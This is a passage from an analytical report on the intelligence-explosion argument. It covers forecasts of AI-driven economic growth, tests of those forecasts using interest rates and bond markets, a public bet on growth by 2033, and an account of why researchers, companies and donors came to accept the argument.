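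Respondents were also very unsure. For 2045–2049, assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Some of the AI specialists expected growth above 10%.

The survey's low response rate is a serious weakness. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers corrected for this, but the AI groups were too small for a similar correction.

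The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, has since published further results. In each group, roughly four people in five expected the world to look much the same at the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The institute's analysts pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect measured productivity, and they also cited shortages of energy and chips. But the question was not about output, and a country growing by 5% a year might not look very different after four years.

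### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page from September 2026, includes much faster growth in its three scenarios for the American economy. The page uses a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones had both worked on the theory of explosive growth before writing the paper.

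| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
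| Output compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the year to the start of 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model's economy grows by 2% a year. In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30% of all work by 2030 (half of the tasks, at 60% use). That raises total factor productivity by 13%, which accounts for less than half of the extra output. Most of the rest comes from investment, because the stock of machines, buildings and computers is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors can expand this stock faster than past saving rates would suggest, since they can raise money for data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two. If construction took longer, growth by 2030 would be lower.

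Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself recursively. The model doesn't show how such AI would come about, because it takes AI's abilities as given and calculates their effects. AI also speeds up research in the model, but by 2030 this adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they think this figure is probably a lower bound.

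Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. The model leaves out advanced robots, financial crises and any fall in demand as workers lose their jobs.

The survey's rapid level includes capable robots, so it assumes more advanced AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario does. Yet the median economist forecast less growth for that level than Anthropic projects in its *substantial* scenario. The main difference is probably how quickly companies put AI to use. Anthropic assumes a rate of adoption, while the economists in the survey had to predict it, and many cited slow adoption in the past.

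Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked them what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but did not ask about growth. Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through their model, which gave median growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030 and an average of about 3.7% a year over 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, they predicted 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, but the gap is large. Either people have not worked out what their views about AI imply, or the model overestimates how much growth AI use would produce.

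### Why levels and growth rates give different impressions

In the substantial scenario, output in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. That gain looks modest, at about four years of ordinary growth, but the economy is by then growing by 5.4% a year, faster than the 4.7% it reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

The level of output reflects all the growth since AI arrived, while the growth rate covers only the last year. In Anthropic's scenarios, almost all of the difference appears after 2027, so by 2030 the growth rate has risen a great deal but the level has had little time to rise.

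The extreme scenario can mislead in the other direction, because its output figure alone does not show whether rapid growth would last. An output of $44.4 trillion is about 40% more than in mid-2026, which takes average growth of about 10% a year. Growth reaches 15.4% only in the final year. If it then returned to normal, Americans would be about a third richer than they would have been without AI, but if it stayed at 15.4%, the economy would double every four and a half years. Clark has used the $44 trillion figure in public and, according to EconoTimes, called the prospect outlandish.

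### What the American data show so far

Official statistics show no acceleration yet. In its 1 July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that output was growing at around its historical average, with no break in the growth of labour productivity or total factor productivity.

AI has already affected growth in another way, through spending on equipment and buildings. Business Today estimated that this spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). If output grew by its usual 2% to 3%, that was about half to two-thirds of all growth. The net contribution may be smaller, because the United States imports many of the chips and imports do not count towards its output.

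Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anybody later does useful work with it. But investment adds to growth only when companies invest more than they did the year before. If they spent the same amount the next year, the contribution would drop to zero. To keep adding 1.39 points, they would have to increase their spending by a similar share of the economy every year. So this boom is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not yet that AI has made the economy more productive.

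Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to raise productivity after a delay. He compares the present to 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about a decade later. One explanation is that companies must first reorganise and retrain, which costs money but produces little that statisticians count, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Messer, who founded an AI company, thinks the delay will be five to eight years this time. The explanation is plausible, but weak productivity figures cannot support it, because they would also appear if AI had little effect.

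In its tracker, the Stanford lab looks beyond the headline figures to revisit Nordhaus's question of whether an economic singularity is approaching. Of the tracker's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. Overall, the lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the stock of business capital. Nordhaus's two positive signs were very similar. The lab's two indicators had both been rising for years before language models existed, and its method can count the continuation of an old trend as strong evidence. The method simulates how each indicator might look today if it had stayed around its 2010 level, then rates the evidence as strong if the actual value is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

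Capital's share of spending on electronics may be a better guide to explosive growth than more familiar indicators. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital, and how much to workers, along the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour. In July that share was flat or falling slightly.

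None of this rules out Anthropic's extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and stay close together until 2027. Korinek, now an economist at Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show which path the economy is on. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds, however, that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

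### A test based on interest rates

People who expect an economic explosion have reason to change their behaviour before it arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a test on this idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who expect to be extremely rich in ten years have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow, while those who expect humanity to be extinct by then have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

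The textbook version of this relationship is

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* is impatience, including the chance of dying, and *θ* measures how strongly people dislike being poor now and rich later. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. An annual extinction risk of 5% would raise *ρ*, and therefore the real interest rate, by about 5 percentage points.

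Real interest rates had not risen in this way. In the data Chow and colleagues used, they had never been above 5%. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero that March. In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors had made an enormous mistake. If investors were mistaken, anyone who recognised it could make money by betting that rates would rise.

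Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether expected growth affects interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using forecasts and bond data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their long-run growth estimate by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. The direction fits the theory, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

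The test can detect a widespread belief that an explosion is likely, but it is poor at detecting a belief that one is merely possible. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within ten years, everybody will be either dead or too rich to care about the money from a bond. To them, a ten-year bond has a 10% chance of being worthless, so its price falls by 10%. That raises its yield by only about one percentage point a year. The same price fall raises the yield on a 30-year bond by about a third of a point. A 50% chance would raise the ten-year yield by about seven points, which would be easy to detect.

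By July 2026 the Stanford lab described ten-year real interest rates as elevated but within their historical range. A small chance of transformative AI would raise rates by about this much, but many ordinary causes could also explain the rise.

### Objections to the test

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This matters for new products, for example. People who expect to be able to buy an extra 50 healthy years in 2040 should save for them, however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link would also break if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction.

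Uncertainty may also push interest rates down, because households that AI might either make very rich or leave without an income may save more as a precaution.

Models by the economist Caleb Maresca suggest that AI could either raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In his 2026 model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The rate falls because AI transfers wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, and the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

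Chow and colleagues had anticipated an objection about inequality. They argued that asset prices mostly reflect what wealthy people want, so interest rates should still rise if those people expect to become far richer. The dispute is therefore about whether the price of safe bonds is determined by people who expect to gain from AI or by people who fear losing from it.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth may raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A government could also take over a company that developed transformative AI, and extinction would make every share worthless.

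### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) applies a narrower test by measuring how interest rates changed around 30 AI model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth.

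Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Yields fell mainly around these releases, and the changes around the others were small enough to be due to chance. The pattern held when the economists dropped any three releases or accounted for other economic news.

In the simplest model of bond prices, an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. If the effect was on growth, 30 releases would together lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, a very large amount for an economy that normally grows by 2%. Either much of the effect faded after the six weeks or the simple model is wrong.

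Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though growth expectations rise:

- AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain in safe bonds.
- Owners of risky assets gain at the expense of the households that buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's later model.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

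Howard Kung and James Paron are among the economists who propose the last explanation, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. They report that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones. These results fit an explanation based on who gets the gains from AI better than one based only on how capable AI becomes, though they do not prove it.

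Investment plans suggest higher expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who estimated how much growth would be needed to justify technology companies' spending on AI. They found that it would take high growth, but their estimate was very uncertain. Bond yields and investment plans seem to point in opposite directions, but they may reflect the views of different people.

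### A bet on growth by 2033

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll backed his doubts about double-digit growth with a public bet on X. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033.

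The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. If statisticians include AI systems in the population, the bet will still use the number of humans. No money is in escrow, and both sides are relying on their reputations.

At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning. But people who expect such growth also expect to be much richer when they collect, so the winnings would matter less to them than the same sum today. The interest-rate test uses the same reasoning, which suggests that MacAskill's side should want a chance well above 20% before accepting. MacAskill has partly avoided the problem by asking for his winnings to go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

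The bet's threshold is very high. If output per person grew by 14% a year from 2030 to 2033, Americans would be almost 70% richer after four years and Moll would still win. Growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario would fall far short of the threshold, but in its extreme scenario Moll would probably lose around the start of 2030. An economic explosion that began in 2034 would come too late to count.

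Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but called the disagreement genuine and important. By November more people had apparently joined. EconoTimes, summarising Arnold Kling's account, listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Hanson expected machines to speed up growth enormously, but not this soon.

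## Why the argument gained acceptance

Neither the measurements of AI research nor the economic data have settled whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Yet by 2026 company founders, economists and officials took the argument far more seriously than the AAAI panel had in 2009. One explanation is that AI systems began to do research work, which gave people evidence for the argument. Another is that companies and investors profit from the claim. Donors and institutes may also have given the idea respectable advocates, and new terms may have made it easier to discuss. All four explanations could be partly true, but each would have persuaded different people at different times, so the timing helps to distinguish them.

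### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely the same argument was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

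| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

Acceptance of the intelligence explosion argument among surveyed experts changed little between 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 29% of respondents in 2016 and 33% in 2022 found the argument likely or quite likely to be correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts the share at 29% in 2023. With samples of this size, a real change of up to about eight percentage points could have gone undetected, but a much larger one could not.

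*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, fourteen months later and after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. Researchers changed their minds about how soon people could build such machines, which is Good's first premise, but not about the feedback that would follow. This was a reasonable response to ChatGPT, because its abilities are evidence of what machines can do, but not of whether discoveries get easier faster than they get harder.

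The typical researcher also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of machines reaching that level, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 20% figure as a sign of support for the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth. A sceptic could cite the same figure to show that most researchers thought a sudden explosion unlikely.

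The surveys have weaknesses. Only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 and 15% of those contacted in 2023 responded. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions. The question assumes that AI does nearly all research, so someone who thought this would never happen could still call the argument correct.

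AI Impacts is also close to the people who promoted the argument. In 2022 it thanked Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the FTX Future Fund, among others. The fund was a donor that had encouraged the project before its parent company went bankrupt. If these ties had biased the results, they would probably have shown growing belief in the argument, but they did not.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

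These figures cannot be added to the survey series because the sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose some of them because they had published on the subject, and found ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews are more useful for comparing workplaces. Every participant from a leading AI company had thought about such scenarios and described regular discussions of them at work, while academics had often given them little thought. Participants attributed this difference to first-hand experience, commercial incentives, the kind of people who join AI companies, and academics' fear of ridicule.

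### AI systems began to do research

People who accept the argument usually say they are responding to what they have seen. One former employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and the objections from those years that turned out to be false.

Forecasters outside the companies have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 a panel of experts predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That score came from solving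 five of only 15 problems, though, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved three, so the gain was smaller than the percentages suggest.

Evidence that AI can do research is more recent. According to GovAI, the best systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds in 2023, but by 2026 they were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

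ChatGPT came out in 2022, too late to persuade the argument's first believers. Yudkowsky's institute, DeepMind and Altman's first warnings all date from 2015 or earlier, and the formal growth models appeared in 2017. By then, better image and speech recognition had made capable machines seem closer. That probably helps explain why economists held a conference on AI, but it was not evidence that AI research would speed itself up.

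The economists could model what would follow from an assumption without believing it, so they did not need such evidence. Their models made the argument a respectable subject in economics, which is a much weaker form of acceptance than expecting an intelligence explosion to happen.

Evidence best explains why the most recent converts accepted the argument, especially policymakers and the scientists who signed the September 2026 warning. The signatories base much of their case on changes within the previous year, but they write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. This evidence is a good reason to watch AI research closely, but it does not yet justify expecting an explosion.

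### Companies and investors gain from the claim

Critics of the industry see talk of AGI as a sales pitch. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Alex Hanna, a co-author of *The AI Con*, argues that promises of AGI help to justify huge projects, such as OpenAI's data-centre venture Stargate, and limits on regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. She suggests asking anyone who promotes AGI what social or political problems they want to hide.

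These critics are attacking AGI in general, but the prospect of an intelligence explosion makes the pitch to investors stronger. An ordinary technical lead brings a few years of profit, but if AI research speeds itself up, a small lead might become permanent, as Anthropic suggested to investors in 2023. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than to peer reviewers.

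The dates give this explanation only weak support. Zuckerberg's letter about self-improving AI and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both appeared within days of financial announcements, but companies of this size report results, raise money or sign large contracts so often that almost any essay would appear close to one of these events.

OpenAI had attracted billions of dollars and committed to spending far more before it announced target dates for an automated researcher. The plan therefore cannot have attracted the earlier money, though it may have helped justify the spending. The start-ups that raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 are a clearer case of the argument attracting investment, because they were selling self-improving AI.

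Defenders of the companies reply that a business interested only in hype would not ask for limits on itself. Altman called for regulation as early as 2015, and Pachocki and Clark signed the September 2026 warning, which asks governments to oversee their employers.

The critics have an answer to this too. A warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises the product, and asking for rules costs little until somebody writes them. In the summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to evade accountability. (DAIR is a research institute that Gebru founded.)

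Actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence than its warnings or requests. The record of such actions is mixed. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, but it had already dropped its promise to stop training if safety fell behind.

Commercial interest explains well why the argument became so prominent in 2025 and 2026, but not why people believed it before there was anything to sell, or why university researchers with no AI product signed the September warning. It also has no bearing on whether the argument is correct, since companies can profit from true claims as well as false ones. But it means that a chief executive's confidence should count for less than a measurement that outsiders can check.

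### Donors, institutes and a shared outlook

A small group of donors was paying people to think about advanced AI long before the companies had products. Campos and Schiff trace how this group grew in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Yudkowsky's institute at first aimed to speed up the arrival of AGI, and turned to the dangers only in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who backed both DeepMind and the institute. Bostrom exchanged ideas with the institute's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*.

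The group also gave newcomers a route to follow. A student could read Bostrom's book, join an online forum, get career advice from people with the same concerns and find a job at an AI company or a policy institute. Forecasting projects and essay prizes drew in others. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the spread of the argument, also paid people to test it. In March 2023 it launched a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft 2023). Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risks.

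Gebru and Torres gave a more hostile account of the same network at a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bostrom had links to almost all of them, and Torres says the acronym began as a way to avoid listing such links for each person. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, because transhumanists hope to create beings superior to present humans.

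Gebru recalled that people with these views used to be on the fringe of AI, and that many in the field laughed when Musk compared AI to summoning the devil. A few years later, she said, nobody could avoid these people because they were at the forefront of funding. Her example was Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, the year OpenAI was founded.

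That date fits the founders and their early backers much better than the arrival of AI research agents does. The term "TESCREAL" is less convincing. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether we learn anything from applying it to a group of loosely connected beliefs. The label covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who expect it to kill everyone. Torres replies in effect that the two camps share a vision of the future and differ mainly over the probability of disaster. But that probability matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund or ban a technology. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the movement's origins, the history of transhumanism is irrelevant to how quickly ideas get harder to find.

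Other critics compare the belief to religion. Just Tech, a site of the Social Science Research Council, likens fears of superintelligence to the biblical war of Gog and Magog, a final crisis that leads to redemption. Such parallels may help explain why the idea appeals to some people, but they cannot explain why acceptance rose when it did, because the religious stories were just as familiar in 1965.

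A close network can also protect an idea from criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Campos and Schiff report a similar complaint, that only a minority of the people at Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes had a background in technical AI research.

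Comparing countries provides a rough test of how much the network matters. If AI's abilities alone persuaded people, researchers with access to good models should hold similar views everywhere. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that researchers' views depend partly on whom they work with. They also count against the simplest version of the commercial explanation, since Chinese companies want investment too.

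Institutions therefore explain why the argument gained acceptance among the founders, the early donors and the researchers Open Philanthropy hired to study explosive growth. They explain less about why it gained acceptance among the growth theorists of 2017, who already had secure positions in ordinary economics.

### From "singularity" to "AI research automation"

The older term, "singularity", had become a liability. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that it was a good term "though it is mocked". A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But an academic could study AI research automation without mentioning the singularity.

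The newer terms also named things that people could measure. In 2009 Horvitz's panel expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion without specifying a rate or a threshold. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at a range of AI research tasks by 2027. In late 2025 the institute's panel divided the subject further, into coding scores, junior hiring, company value per employee and data-centre capacity.

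Regulators can ask companies to report figures of this kind, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. Companies could not have reported how close they were to Vinge's singularity in the same way.

But the change of words came too late to explain why economists took an interest. Nordhaus put "economic singularity" in the title of his 2015 paper, and Aghion and his co-authors used "singularity" in 2017. Davidson's report on "explosive growth" followed in 2021. Clark still used the old word in front of the IMF. The new terms probably helped the argument spread among officials and cautious academics after others had taken it up, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

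Some of the apparent rise in acceptance is agreement with a smaller claim. Field and colleagues counted a system as automating AI research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They adapted this from a definition that required a system able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Today's systems easily meet the looser definition, and someone can agree that they do without accepting Good's argument.

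A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a limit on AI becomes, the less it matches the danger people had in mind. For instance, a company could stay below a reporting threshold for code written by AI while its research sped up for some other reason.

### People who changed their minds

Horvitz may not have changed his mind, although he looks like the clearest convert because he chaired the panel that recorded scepticism in 2009 and signed the warning in 2026. A chair has to report the group's opinion whether or not he shares it, and the 2026 paper claims only that an explosion is possible. Somebody who put the probability at 10% in both years could have signed both documents. The 2026 paper does not explain how any of its authors reached their views.

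Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, said sentiment changed around 2014 because machines had begun to see and hear. Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory of the 2026 paper, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Both reasons concern how soon capable machines will arrive. The surveys of 2022 and 2023 found the same kind of change.

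Others still accepted the argument but changed their minds about whether to welcome the result, as Good had by 1998 and Yudkowsky's institute did in 2005. Torres moved in the opposite direction from most, working among longtermists for years before becoming one of their best-known critics. Torres gave largely moral reasons, including racist and ableist attitudes they found in the movement. Hardly anyone has publicly described changing their mind about the premise missing from Good's argument, that better machines can outpace diminishing returns.

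Acceptance can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading AI companies. If doubters also leave those companies, as LeCun left Meta, the share of believers inside them grows. To separate persuasion from this sorting, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question over many years. AI Impacts contacted its 2016 respondents again in 2022 to make that comparison, but this was a few months before ChatGPT and several years before AI systems began to do much of AI research.
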